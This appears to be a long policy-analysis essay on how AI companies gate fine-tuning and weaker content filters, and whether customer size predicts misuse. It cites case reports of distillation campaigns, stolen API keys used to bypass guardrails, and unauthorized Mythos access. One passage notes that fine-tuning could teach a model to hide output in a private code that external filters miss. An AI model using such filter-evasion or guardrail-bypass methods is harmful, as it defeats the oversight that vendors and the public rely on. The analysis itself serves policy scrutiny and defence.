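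But Microsoft uses account status to decide who may apply for weaker guardrails. Suppose a three-person security firm writes fake phishing emails to train its clients' employees, and a supermarket chain with a Microsoft account team wants a chatbot that won't refuse recipes that mention knives. The security firm has a much better reason to ask, but only the chain is eligible. Microsoft does invite customers without an account team to submit the same forms, and promises to contact them about any programme they could join.

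The cost of review partly justifies requiring an account team. An application that takes staff a week or two to process is presumably expensive, and Microsoft already knows something about customers who have an account team. But those customers must also fill in the form. If the answers are enough to judge a supermarket with an account team, they ought to be enough to judge a security firm without one, perhaps with an identity check and a fee to cover the extra work.

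Amazon's rule is similar but leaves more room for small customers. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) announced that organisations with "approved business use cases" could adjust moderation in four areas, which Amazon calls safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. Protections for children and privacy stay on for everyone. Amazon's *Teaching models to forget* lists customers who might need this, including a media company that summarises scripts full of swearing, a legal team that handles disturbing evidence, and a security team that wants a sample phishing email for staff training.

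In its 2025 announcement and its setup instructions for Nova Forge, Amazon told customers to contact their account manager. In the Nova Forge instructions, it also mentions using the adjusted settings with custom models. In the later article, Amazon says customers can contact their account team or open a support case, which doesn't require an account manager. Amazon can evidently handle such requests from customers without one, which weakens the claim that a company must accept them only from managed accounts.

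Amazon also does some monitoring however much a customer has paid. When a Nova Forge customer deploys its model on SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform, automated classifiers check for harmful content and suspicious patterns, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. Amazon doesn't store the prompts or answers and no employee reads them, but it may demand an explanation from the customer and suspend access if it doesn't get one. A bank can therefore keep its records private from Amazon's staff and still be monitored, which addresses the confidentiality concern that companies often give as a reason for less monitoring.

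Google's rules are the hardest to defend. In the forum thread *Trying to understand purpose and safeguards around safety settings*, a developer of an interactive story game reported that Google's filter rated flirting between characters as highly likely to be sexually explicit, so the developer would have had to drop romance from the game. When a customer tried to switch the filter to "block none", Google's system returned an error message with two solutions. The customer could ask its Google account team to put it on an allowlist, or switch to monthly invoiced billing.

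The allowlist may have involved questions about the product. According to the message, customers could change their billing method without explaining why they wanted unfiltered answers. Invoiced billing might still provide rough evidence of identity, since Google is extending credit and presumably wants to know that a real business will pay. But creditworthiness has little to do with whether a business should have a sexually explicit chatbot, and the story game had a good reason for wanting unfiltered answers but no opportunity to give it through the billing route.

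Invoiced billing also affected monitoring. In a notice that applied in September 2025, Google Cloud said its employees might review prompts that its system had flagged as possible abuse, and might contact or suspend the customer. Customers with invoiced accounts were exempt and everyone else had to request an opt-out, so the rule closely followed commercial status.

Google has since made one of these restrictions largely pointless. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, as of July 2026, the filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but "block none" remains a restricted setting. "Block none" returns scores for how harmful an answer might be, which a customer can use to run its own filter, while "off" doesn't return them. Google therefore restricts the setting that would be more helpful to a responsible developer. The restriction is most likely left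 over from the older rule, but the default setting suggests that Google no longer thinks only trusted customers should have unfiltered answers.

The defence of all these exemptions assumes that the customers who get them are less likely to be malicious than ordinary customers. In the earlier formula for expected harm, u is the chance that nobody stops a case of misuse. Suppose filters and monitoring together stop four cases out of five, so that u is 0.2, and removing them raises u to 0.8. An exempt customer then poses no more risk than an ordinary one only if it is at most a quarter as likely to be malicious. If its larger volume of use also doubled the harm done in each case, it would have to be at most an eighth as likely.

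## Whether big or established customers are less likely to misuse a model

To judge whether big or established customers are less likely to misuse a model, outsiders would need to know what share of malicious customers and what share of legitimate customers are big or established.

### How to measure a screening rule

The standard measure of a screen is the likelihood ratio, which is the share of malicious applicants who pass divided by the share of legitimate applicants who pass. The company multiplies the odds that an applicant is malicious by this ratio to get the odds for an applicant who has passed. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more passing lowers them. If the ratio is above 1, the applicants who pass are a riskier group than those who applied.

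Suppose one applicant in 10,000 is malicious. A spending threshold that 20% of malicious applicants and 30% of legitimate ones can meet has a ratio of 0.67. A review of identity and purpose that 10% of malicious applicants and 90% of legitimate ones pass has a ratio of 0.11. With a million applicants, 100 of them malicious, these invented percentages give the following results:

| Rule | Malicious applicants admitted | Legitimate applicants turned away | Malicious share of those admitted |
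|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 100 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Lottery for 30% of applicants | 30 | About 700,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Spending threshold | 20 | About 700,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Review of identity and purpose | 10 | About 100,000 | 1 in 90,000 |
| Review and threshold together | 2 | About 730,000 | 1 in 135,000 |

The spending threshold keeps out 80 of the 100 malicious applicants, only ten more than a lottery for the same number of places would. The review keeps out 90 and turns away a seventh as many legitimate customers, or about 1,100 for each malicious applicant it stops, compared with about 8,700 for the threshold.

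If big spenders are as likely as anyone else to pass the review, adding the spending threshold to the review would stop eight more malicious applicants but exclude another 630,000 legitimate ones, or about 79,000 for each malicious applicant stopped. A company that feared enough harm to accept that loss would probably do better to improve its review.

The ratio also matters for customers who get weaker guardrails. In the earlier example, they had to be at most a quarter as likely to be malicious as ordinary customers. A ratio of 0.67 is well above that limit, while 0.11 is low enough even if these customers could do twice as much harm.

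Real spending thresholds may work worse than the hypothetical one. Stanford HAI reported in 2024 that researchers had undone the safeguards of a major commercial model for less than $0.20. The $250 that OpenAI required at the time for GPT-4o mini was more than 1,000 times as much, so the threshold would have been almost the whole cost of an attack. That might deter someone who was merely curious, or a student with a harmless project, but it would hardly affect a criminal group. If 40% of malicious applicants and only 30% of legitimate ones could meet a threshold, malicious applicants would be 1.33 times as likely to qualify, and the company would do better to choose applicants at random.

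Companies have since published a good deal about who misuses their models. Most of the cases involve ordinary access rather than fine-tuning, so they are indirect evidence about restrictions on access to fine-tuning.

### Well-funded users who pose as small customers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using distillation to copy its models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies could presumably have afforded any of OpenAI's published usage tiers, but Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so they had to hide who they were.

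The copying had grown by September 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described further campaigns by seven Chinese AI developers. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, one of China's largest companies. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. If each exchange cost five cents, an account would spend $250 in about six days. A rule that counts only past payments would move these accounts up the tiers because of their heavy copying.

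By contrast, Anthropic found that 5,380 Moonshot accounts sent almost 300,000 requests over one ten-day period, or about six per account per day, which is as many as a hobbyist might send. The copying was visible only to someone who could see that the accounts were working together, for instance from shared payment methods or matching timing. An admission rule that examines one account at a time would probably miss this, whether it considers spending or identity.

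The February findings also raise a problem for vetting. According to Anthropic, fraudsters most often set up accounts through programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has since strengthened its checks on all three. Such programmes favour people based on their stated identity and purpose, so a weak review of these may stop far fewer than the 90% of malicious applicants in the example. If 60% of them could pass, the review's ratio would rise to 0.67, the same as the spending threshold's, although the review would still turn away many fewer legitimate customers.

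Even a registered business can be a front. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company with no obvious link to itself to set up a reseller of American models. A vendor that checked only whether the reseller existed would have learned little, but tracing its owners, as Google DeepMind suggests for riskier customers, might have led the vendor to MiniMax.

These cases are debatable evidence about misuse risk, because copying most obviously harms the company whose model is copied. Anthropic argues that copying also poses a wider danger because a copied model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. It also reports from its own research that copying can pass on dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, and it supports the export controls that it says copying undermines.

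OpenAI has made similar accusations. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign against its models that began in early July 2026. OpenAI had earlier told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, an online journal of security law and policy. OpenAI shares Anthropic's commercial interest, but the US government has also accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

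Some well-funded users harmed outsiders more directly. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps whose customers believed they were talking to real people. In two weeks in April 2026, Claude produced about 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 invented personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio sold in-app credits, paid gig workers and used AI heavily, so it would easily have met a spending threshold. Anthropic also linked officials of the United Arab Emirates to an influence campaign with about 300 fake influencer accounts.

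Free users caused harm too. An Iranian group used free accounts in 16 single-person organisations to develop software for spying on other Iranians. Requiring payment might have slowed the group down, and a minimum spend for stronger models would have kept it from using them until it obtained money or a stolen card.

A record of ordinary use was also weak evidence that a customer would not misuse a model. Anthropic identified nine accounts belonging to a Russian team that was developing software for attack drones, and eight of them had done only normal freelance work.

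### Established customers' accounts in the wrong hands

Screening customers doesn't help when someone else is using their accounts. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft found in late July 2024 that people were using its customers' API keys, the secret strings that identify a customer's program to the vendor, to generate illicit content. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) explained that the people responsible, a group it calls Storm-2139, had collected exposed credentials from public sources. The group bypassed the service's guardrails and sold access to others, with instructions for making harmful content such as nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

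Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, alleging that they had used stolen customer API keys to misuse its AI service, and named four of them in February 2025. The customers who owned the keys had been careless, but Microsoft has not accused them of malice. A vendor could have vetted their businesses thoroughly and still missed the risk.

The September report has several cases of the same kind. A lone hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys. An extortion group took a key from a company it had broken into and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An attacker can resell a stolen key or use it for computing that is billed to the owner. The key also provides cover, because the vendor's records attribute the activity to the owner. If the owner is a large, respectable customer, the vendor may also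 be slower to suspect misuse. Anthropic says the thieves took these keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems.

Account theft can undo the value of a screening rule. Suppose three in ten malicious users get in by stealing accounts the company has already admitted, and the other seven apply as in the original example. The malicious pass rate for the spending threshold rises from 20% to 44%, and its ratio from 0.67 to 1.47, which is worse than a lottery. The threshold loses all its value once one malicious user in eight gets in this way. The review's ratio also rises, from 0.11 to 0.41, because checking an account's rightful owner doesn't stop a thief from using it.

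A stolen key does less harm if it isn't enough to start a training job. Microsoft, for example, requires an owner role in the project for fine-tuning, so a thief with only a key might be able to use a customer's model but not train a new one. A company could also require a hardware passkey before every training job, which would protect against theft better than requiring any amount of past spending.

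Giving a few customers special access also makes them more attractive targets. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen ways to get in, and all of them failed. The same group ran a scheme that captured verified sessions as victims completed genuine identity checks for other services. Criminals can therefore get past an identity check much as they can get past a payment-history requirement, though stealing a verified identity takes more effort than spending $250.

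Some established customers also get a promise that the vendor will store none of their prompts or answers, an arrangement called zero data retention. In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell. Some of the scientists had links to military institutions. The platform had used a zero-retention service to hide what its users were asking.

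Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. Anthropic doesn't say that the scientists meant any harm. It concluded that safe access to such abilities requires "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy", along with enough stored data to spot misuse. This supports vetting customers, but it also weighs against monitoring them less as a reward for passing.

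### The Mythos breach

Claude Mythos Preview had one of the most selective access policies in the industry, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported in April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments".

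The unauthorized users used Mythos regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). No harm seems to have followed. Since they got in through a vendor, the breach isn't evidence that any of the roughly 40 companies on Anthropic's list was careless or dishonest.

It does show how much restricted access depends on everyone who has it. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the selected companies had probably been able to use the model. Lindner thought a leak became more likely with every organisation Anthropic added.

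Large customers have a higher risk of leaks because they tend to give more people access. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it. A security firm with ten employees would then have about a 1% chance of a leak. A large company that gave 100 people access would have about a 10% chance, and the chance of at least one leak among 40 such companies would be about 98%. Big companies can lower these odds by restricting access and logging what employees do, and they may be better at this than small ones. But a vendor can't tell which companies do so unless it asks, and the published admission rules for fine-tuning don't include that question.

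### Why a vendor might still trust large customers

Those who favour big customers reasonably reply that a vendor can identify, sue and cut off a large company far more easily than an anonymous account. The threat of losing access or being sued deters only people the vendor can find.

The cases partly support this. None of them involves a large business that openly misused a model under its own name and contract. Alibaba needed thousands of false accounts, and MiniMax hid behind a shell company. Microsoft had to sue ten defendants without knowing any of their names, and it later traced members of the network to several countries. If a well-known bank had done the same, Microsoft could have named it in the first complaint.

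Lawsuits can have some effect even on people who start out anonymous. After a court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on, some suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Microsoft called this a powerful deterrent, but it was judging its own lawsuit and gave no figures for how much abuse had stopped.

Cutting off a known business should also be more effective. The operator of the platform for life scientists returned within days under new identities. A supermarket chain couldn't easily do that, because its name, contracts and staff would identify it.

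However, most of these advantages come from knowing who the customer is rather than from how much it spends. A registered three-person firm with a verified owner is also easy to find. Suing it may recover less, since it has fewer assets, but the vendor would hesitate less to cut it off. A vendor that earns $10 million a year from a customer has more reason to accept a doubtful explanation than one that earns $2,000.

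A large contract might still be a much better signal than a $250 threshold. Before signing one, a vendor usually learns the customer's legal name, its line of business and who is responsible for the account. If that is why large customers are safer, the vendor could ask small customers for the same information. Spending would be a useful additional signal only if, among customers who had given this information, bigger spenders were less likely to misuse the model. None of the reported cases tests whether they are.

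The cases are also selective. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". This probably favours states and large companies over ordinary fraudsters, so the prominence of wealthy offenders in the report doesn't show that wealthy customers are more likely to misuse a model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) is also a collection of case studies.

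Selection bias could also make big customers look safer than they are. Vendors that have promised not to store a customer's data have fewer chances to notice misuse, and they may prefer to deal privately with a valuable client. A shortage of published cases about large customers could therefore mean either that they behave well or that nobody is looking very hard.

### No misuse rates by customer type

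Anthropic publishes ban totals as well as case studies, but the totals don't separate free users, small developers and enterprises. On its transparency page, Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The bans were for several kinds of rule-breaking, including use from unsupported countries.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) made the most detailed comparison in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an Anthropic study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much Claude had contributed and the observed or potential impact. Risk did not differ statistically between users of the chat interface, the API and the coding tools. Technical skill correlated only weakly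 (0.28) with the rest of the score.

The strongest marker of high risk was a request for help moving between machines inside a network the user had already broken into. The 54 users who asked for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. This suggests that monitoring what customers do may be more useful than sorting them by account type.

But Guru and colleagues did not compare customers by size or spending. They studied only banned accounts for which they had enough detail to classify the techniques. Their results can be used to identify which malicious users are more dangerous, but not which customers are more likely to be malicious, because calculating a likelihood ratio also requires data on legitimate customers.

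Enterprise customers' share of misuse is hard to interpret without knowing their share of all accounts. Suppose a vendor disclosed that a quarter of its confirmed misuse cases came from enterprise accounts. If enterprises held half of all accounts, the ratio for enterprise status would be about 0.5, and favouring them would make some sense. If they held 1% of accounts, the ratio would be about 25, and the vendor should watch them more closely than other customers.

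Even with both numbers, a vendor would have to decide whether to measure misuse per account, per employee or per request. A bank with 10,000 employees on one contract might have more cases than a single developer but far fewer per employee or per request. Expected harm per account matters most in deciding whom to admit, because the vendor admits or refuses the whole account.

No major AI company appears to publish misuse rates by customer tier, for fine-tuning or any other use. Outsiders can't tell whether the ratio for a real spending threshold is above or below 1, or whether long-standing enterprise customers are safer than small firms that have passed an identity check. The companies have both the billing records and the ban records, so they could make a rough estimate, though it would be least reliable for customers whose data they have agreed not to keep.

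## What happened when gates were opened, tightened or lifted

When a company changes its access rules can show what the rules depended on. If the gates are there for safety, they should change when someone finds a new danger or a safeguard passes its tests. If they are there to segment the market, they should change with competition and the stage of a model's commercial life. If they are there to control costs, they should change with the supply of chips and staff.

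Single dates are weak evidence, because AI companies do something commercial almost all the time. Suppose that a company or one of its rivals launches a product, changes a price or raises money every ten days on average, at random times. The chance that at least one such event falls within a week of a given gate change, before or after it, is

1 − e^(−14/10)

or about 75%, even if the two have nothing to do with each other. If public safety news that bears on the gate arrives only once every 60 days, the same formula gives about 21%. So a critic who spots a product launch next to a gate change has learned very little, and a nearby safety event deserves more weight. Companies can also find and fix flaws without telling anyone, so a lack of public safety news doesn't prove that safety played no part.

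Conditions that a company announces in advance are better evidence because they leave it less room to choose a convenient reason later. Comparing two gates on the same model also helps, since the model's dangers are the same for both.

### GPT-4o mini in the summer of 2024

On 23 July 2024 OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o mini to customers in its two highest usage tiers. According to *Customize GPT-4o Mini with Fine-Tuning*, it planned to extend access gradually to all tiers, and it offered two million free training tokens a day until 23 September "to encourage early adoption". On 20 August it opened fine-tuning to every paying developer, with the same free tokens. A forum notice, *OpenAI Expands GPT-4o Mini Fine-Tuning Access*, promoted the change as a chance for developers to optimise their projects.

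OpenAI gave no safety reason for either step. In August it described automated safety tests and monitoring of tuned models, but as standing features of the service. It didn't say that anything it learned in the first four weeks had persuaded it to open access to everyone else.

The same announcement contains better evidence against a safety motive. OpenAI also opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o, the larger and stronger model, to all paid tiers at once. A few partners had tested it for a couple of months, but OpenAI never limited it to high-spending customers. If the tier rule had been meant to prevent misuse, OpenAI would have had more reason to apply it to GPT-4o than to GPT-4o mini. The danger was already public, since Stanford HAI had reported months earlier that researchers could strip a commercial model's safeguards for less than $0.20. OpenAI may have thought its checks had improved enough,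 but it published no test results to show that.

Price discrimination doesn't explain the episode well either. At OpenAI's list price of $25 per million training tokens, the free GPT-4o allowance of a million tokens a day was worth up to $875 per organisation by 23 September, three and a half times the $250 a customer had needed to reach tier 4. A chip shortage is also a poor explanation, because a company short of chips wouldn't give away training, although admitting the high tiers first would have spread out the early demand.

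OpenAI's rollout looks most like an ordinary staged launch. It started with the customers who used its API most, then widened access on a timetable it had largely settled at the start. Customers in the high tiers got a four-week lead and up to 56 million extra free tokens. This was a real but small commercial advantage, and the four weeks probably didn't matter much to anyone.

### OpenAI closes its platform

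OpenAI's next big change was to begin closing self-serve fine-tuning in three steps, starting on 7 May 2026. New training will end for everyone on 6 January 2027.

Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quoted the email in which OpenAI explained the shutdown to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that working on prompts had become cheaper and faster than training. As a result, it wrote, "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". OpenAI did not mention misuse in the quoted passage.

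Some people in the industry found this reason credible. Rinat Abdullin, who founded the AI consultancy BitGN, wrote on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, slow and risky for both vendors and users compared with the alternatives. Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that makes monitoring tools for AI systems, thought the market had split. Voss said a few firms such as Cursor and Cognition train models more than ever, with their own specialists and chips, while most others improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model they don't modify. If that is right, a managed service like OpenAI's was losing customers from both groups.

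But OpenAI had itself made fine-tuning less attractive by never letting self-serve customers fine-tune the GPT-5 family. In April 2026 it announced the retirement of a fine-tunable model and recommended GPT-5 nano in its place. A reply in the forum thread *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026) confirmed that customers could not fine-tune the replacement. By May, according to a developer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, supervised fine-tuning was available only for the GPT-4.1 models and RFT only for o4-mini. Customers therefore had to choose between a tuned older model and an untuned newer one. Many unsurprisingly chose the newer one, which is weak evidence of how many would have paid to fine-tune GPT-5.5.

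The April reply also assured developers that "Fine-tuning itself is not being removed", but OpenAI began removing it 15 days later. Whoever wrote the reply may not have known. A newly discovered danger is unlikely to explain the sudden reversal, because OpenAI gave existing customers eight more months to train models.

OpenAI's other closures suggest a more ordinary explanation. On 24 March it had told developers that it would shut down its video-generation API. On 3 June, according to OpenAI, it announced the end of reusable prompts, a tool for building AI agents and a platform for testing models. Including fine-tuning, it announced the closure of five developer products in about ten weeks. A shortage of chips could explain dropping video generation, which takes a great deal of computing power, but not reusable prompts, which take almost none to store. OpenAI seems to have been cutting products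 that took staff time and earned too little. One developer who had received the closure email guessed in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* that it was "a way to save money".

From 2 July 2026, OpenAI let customers start a fine-tuning job only if they had used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. A hobbyist who had sent one prompt to a tuned model in June could therefore still start a job, while a bank that spent millions on OpenAI's ordinary models but had never fine-tuned one could not. Market segmentation would have favoured the bank. Safety doesn't explain the rule either, because one prompt in 60 days is almost no evidence that a customer is trustworthy, and the bank would be much easier to identify and sue. The rule makes sense as a way to wind a service down without breaking products that already depend on it.

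Even those customers lost some of their protection on 14 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, along with every tuned version, on 14 January 2027. A customer who trains one of these models on 6 January will be able to use it for about eight days. In practice, RFT on OpenAI's platform ended earlier, on 23 October, when o4-mini was due to shut down.

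OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. It gave three months' notice for these four models and didn't cite any such concern. Microsoft's published plans for the same models also make an urgent danger seem unlikely.

It is unclear whether the closure applies to the largest customers. OpenAI added the same wind-down notice to its April 2024 post about expanding the Custom Models programme, in which its researchers trained models for selected organisations. The notice covers "the fine-tuning platform", and OpenAI may still do such work under contract. If so, that would fit segmentation, but it would fit the cost view equally well, since a customer who pays for weeks of researchers' time covers the cost of the service. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had stopped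 training models even for customers willing to pay millions, because it would then be hard to argue that it closed the cheap route to push buyers towards the expensive one.

### Microsoft keeps training the same models

Microsoft sells many of the same OpenAI models, and during the same months it let its existing customers keep fine-tuning them for longer. In February 2026, davevoutila announced that from April Microsoft would be the "only provider" of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Developers elsewhere had until 31 March to become customers, and could bring their training data and OpenAI code. Microsoft was treating OpenAI's retreat as a chance to win business. Its hundreds of existing customers had run trillions of tokens through tuned versions of the two models, an average of billions each. Demand had apparently narrowed to a small group of heavy users, and Microsoft still wanted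 to serve them.

In February Microsoft promised those customers access to training until at least the end of September 2026. By June it had moved the date to April 2027 and extended the promise to more models. The table compares Microsoft's schedule as of June with OpenAI's dates.

| Model | OpenAI shuts down tuned versions | Microsoft lets existing customers train until at least | Microsoft shuts down tuned versions |
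|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 | 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | 16 April 2027 | 16 October 2027 |

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about o4-mini, and according to another of its pages, training ends when the base model retires. Even so, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 should last nine months longer at Microsoft than at OpenAI. The model's dangers are the same at both companies, so they can't explain why one stopped and the other carried on.

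Differences in how the companies charge may explain it better. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, customers pay by the hour to host a tuned model, even when they don't use it, and Microsoft removes any deployment that sits idle for 15 days. It also sells cheaper training on spare capacity, which it can interrupt when it needs the machines. OpenAI charged for tuned models by the token, so a rarely used model could easily cost OpenAI more than it earned. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this was a serious expense, but it would explain the different decisions without appealing to trust.

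Microsoft also restricts new customers for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. Its general policy is to close a model to new customers 12 months after launch and retire it after 18. An Azure subscription counts as an existing customer only if it has deployed that version of the model, so a large company's second subscription doesn't inherit access from its first, however much the company spends. It also reserves the right to limit new customers in some regions to keep the service working well for existing ones. Because rules based on past use are a routine way to retire products and allocate computing capacity, a similar rule on a fine-tuning platform is no particular reason to infer a judgment about customers.

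Under the June schedule, newcomers could train each of these OpenAI models only until its base model retired, which Microsoft then expected in October 2026. Microsoft has since postponed some of those dates. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027*, a count made from Microsoft's live schedule on 6 December, gives 14 January as the retirement date for an early version of GPT-4o, which in June was due to retire on 1 October. The versions that customers can fine-tune aren't among the 29. They may have retired on time or received a longer extension, so newcomers' access to them in December is uncertain.

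The best evidence in this episode for the segmentation view concerns a different model, GPT-5. OpenAI's platform had been open to any developer with an identity document. On 30 May 2026, 23 days after OpenAI began closing it, Microsoft (2026) moved RFT of GPT-5 from preview to "gated GA", which required approval and was aimed at enterprises. Microsoft described the benefits as stronger compliance guarantees and a service-level agreement, which is a contractual promise about reliability. This sequence closely fits the view that fine-tuning is becoming a privilege of large accounts.

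The sequence is less damning than it looks, because two companies made the two decisions and Microsoft's gate had been stricter when GPT-5 RFT was in private preview. Microsoft was also still widening access to cheaper fine-tuning. In April it had expanded o4-mini training and let customers use GPT-4.1 models as graders (Microsoft, 2026). But Microsoft gave no safety reason for keeping the GPT-5 gate, and it advertised features that large companies pay for. This fits the cost and segmentation views better than the safety view.

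### Mythos Preview, Glasswing and Fable 5

Anthropic restricted use of Claude Mythos Preview in response to a named hazard. It didn't offer fine-tuning of the model, so the case is relevant to the dispute only as a contrasting example of a gate tied to a danger.

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and limited it to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic said at the time that wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Axios also reported that in a later test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system.

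How Anthropic chose the participants is less clear than why it limited them. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* gives priority to "defensive cybersecurity use cases" but sets out no scoring system, deadline or right of appeal. That leaves room for commercial favour, which is part of the basis for critics' charge that safety was a cover for marketing. However, the published payment terms gave participants using Amazon's cloud no way to buy a better place with a bigger contract. They paid by the token with no minimum commitment, and Amazon did not offer the faster service or reserved capacity that it sells at a premium for some other models.

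Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public. It runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released the same day only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Filters on Fable 5 send certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs, told Nolan (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 then largely because it had become more confident in its guardrails.

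Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the clearest natural experiment in the record. They share the same underlying model and cost the same, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic restricted only the one with fewer safeguards, as the safety view predicts. If the purpose were segmentation, Anthropic should have charged more for the restricted version or sold it to any business that would pay.

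A shortage of computing power might partly explain the restricted access. Anthropic may not have had enough chips in April to serve the public. Amazon offered the preview in only two regions, northern Virginia and Melbourne, though previews often start in a few places. Fable 5 also cost twice as much as the standard version of Opus 4.8, and a high price holds down demand. But a shortage would not explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5 restricted after June, because the two models should cost about the same to run, with Fable 5 perhaps slightly more expensive because of its filters.

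Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing shortly before the release. That could explain why the release came in June instead of, say, September, but it can't explain why Anthropic released one version and withheld the other. A company that had let its listing override its caution would probably have chosen looser filters. Penn described the launch settings as "deliberately more conservative" and accepted that the filters would block some legitimate work. In early data, at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions were not passed to the weaker model.

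However, Penn also told Nolan that Anthropic had wanted to make the model generally available "as soon as we could", and Anthropic alone decided when its safeguards were good enough. It tested them itself and brought in outsiders to attack them, but neither Axios nor Nolan reported a passing standard that Anthropic had set beforehand. The condition it announced in April therefore limited the reasons it could give for opening the gate much more than it limited the timing. Commercial pressure could have sped up the work on the filters or lowered the standard they had to meet, and the dates don't show which.

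In effect, Anthropic replaced a gate on customers with a gate on requests. The same approach might be possible for fine-tuning, because filters outside a model remain when a customer retrains it. But a customer could train the model to disguise its output, for instance in a private code, and the filters would then have to recognise a disguise they had not been trained to detect. Anthropic has not let the public fine-tune Fable 5 with these filters in place. This may be because of that difficulty or because it has little interest in selling the service, and the timing does not show which.

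The US government also restricted access to some models. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign access to two of its best models, and OpenAI, at the administration's request, first offered GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Anthropic disputed its order and took the models offline. These restrictions followed concerns about hacking, but they are evidence of what officials wanted and show little about what either company would have chosen by itself.

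### OpenAI's gate for cyber defenders

OpenAI gives its least restricted cyber models only to vetted security researchers, government bodies and corporate partners, according to Axios. In September 2026 OpenAI tightened this gate with the passkey rule for individual members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The change made the service slightly harder to use and brought in no obvious revenue.

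OpenAI is also retiring an older cyber model while keeping the restrictions on its successors. On 5 November it announced that it would retire GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview on 1 February 2027 and advised customers to move to "the most capable cyber model available to you". The replacement a customer gets apparently depends on what OpenAI has cleared that customer to use. If the restrictions were market segmentation, OpenAI would be expected to relax them on the older model once a better one was on sale, but it is withdrawing that model instead. This is only mild evidence against segmentation, because OpenAI routinely retires old preview models, sometimes on as little as two weeks' notice.

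A sceptic could say that security companies are attractive customers and that a reputation for careful vetting helps to win them. Anthropic, too, is planning a standard trusted-access programme for Mythos 5, though Penn gave no date. Vetted access may therefore itself become a product, which could make AI companies slower to lift the gates even after the danger that justified them has faded.

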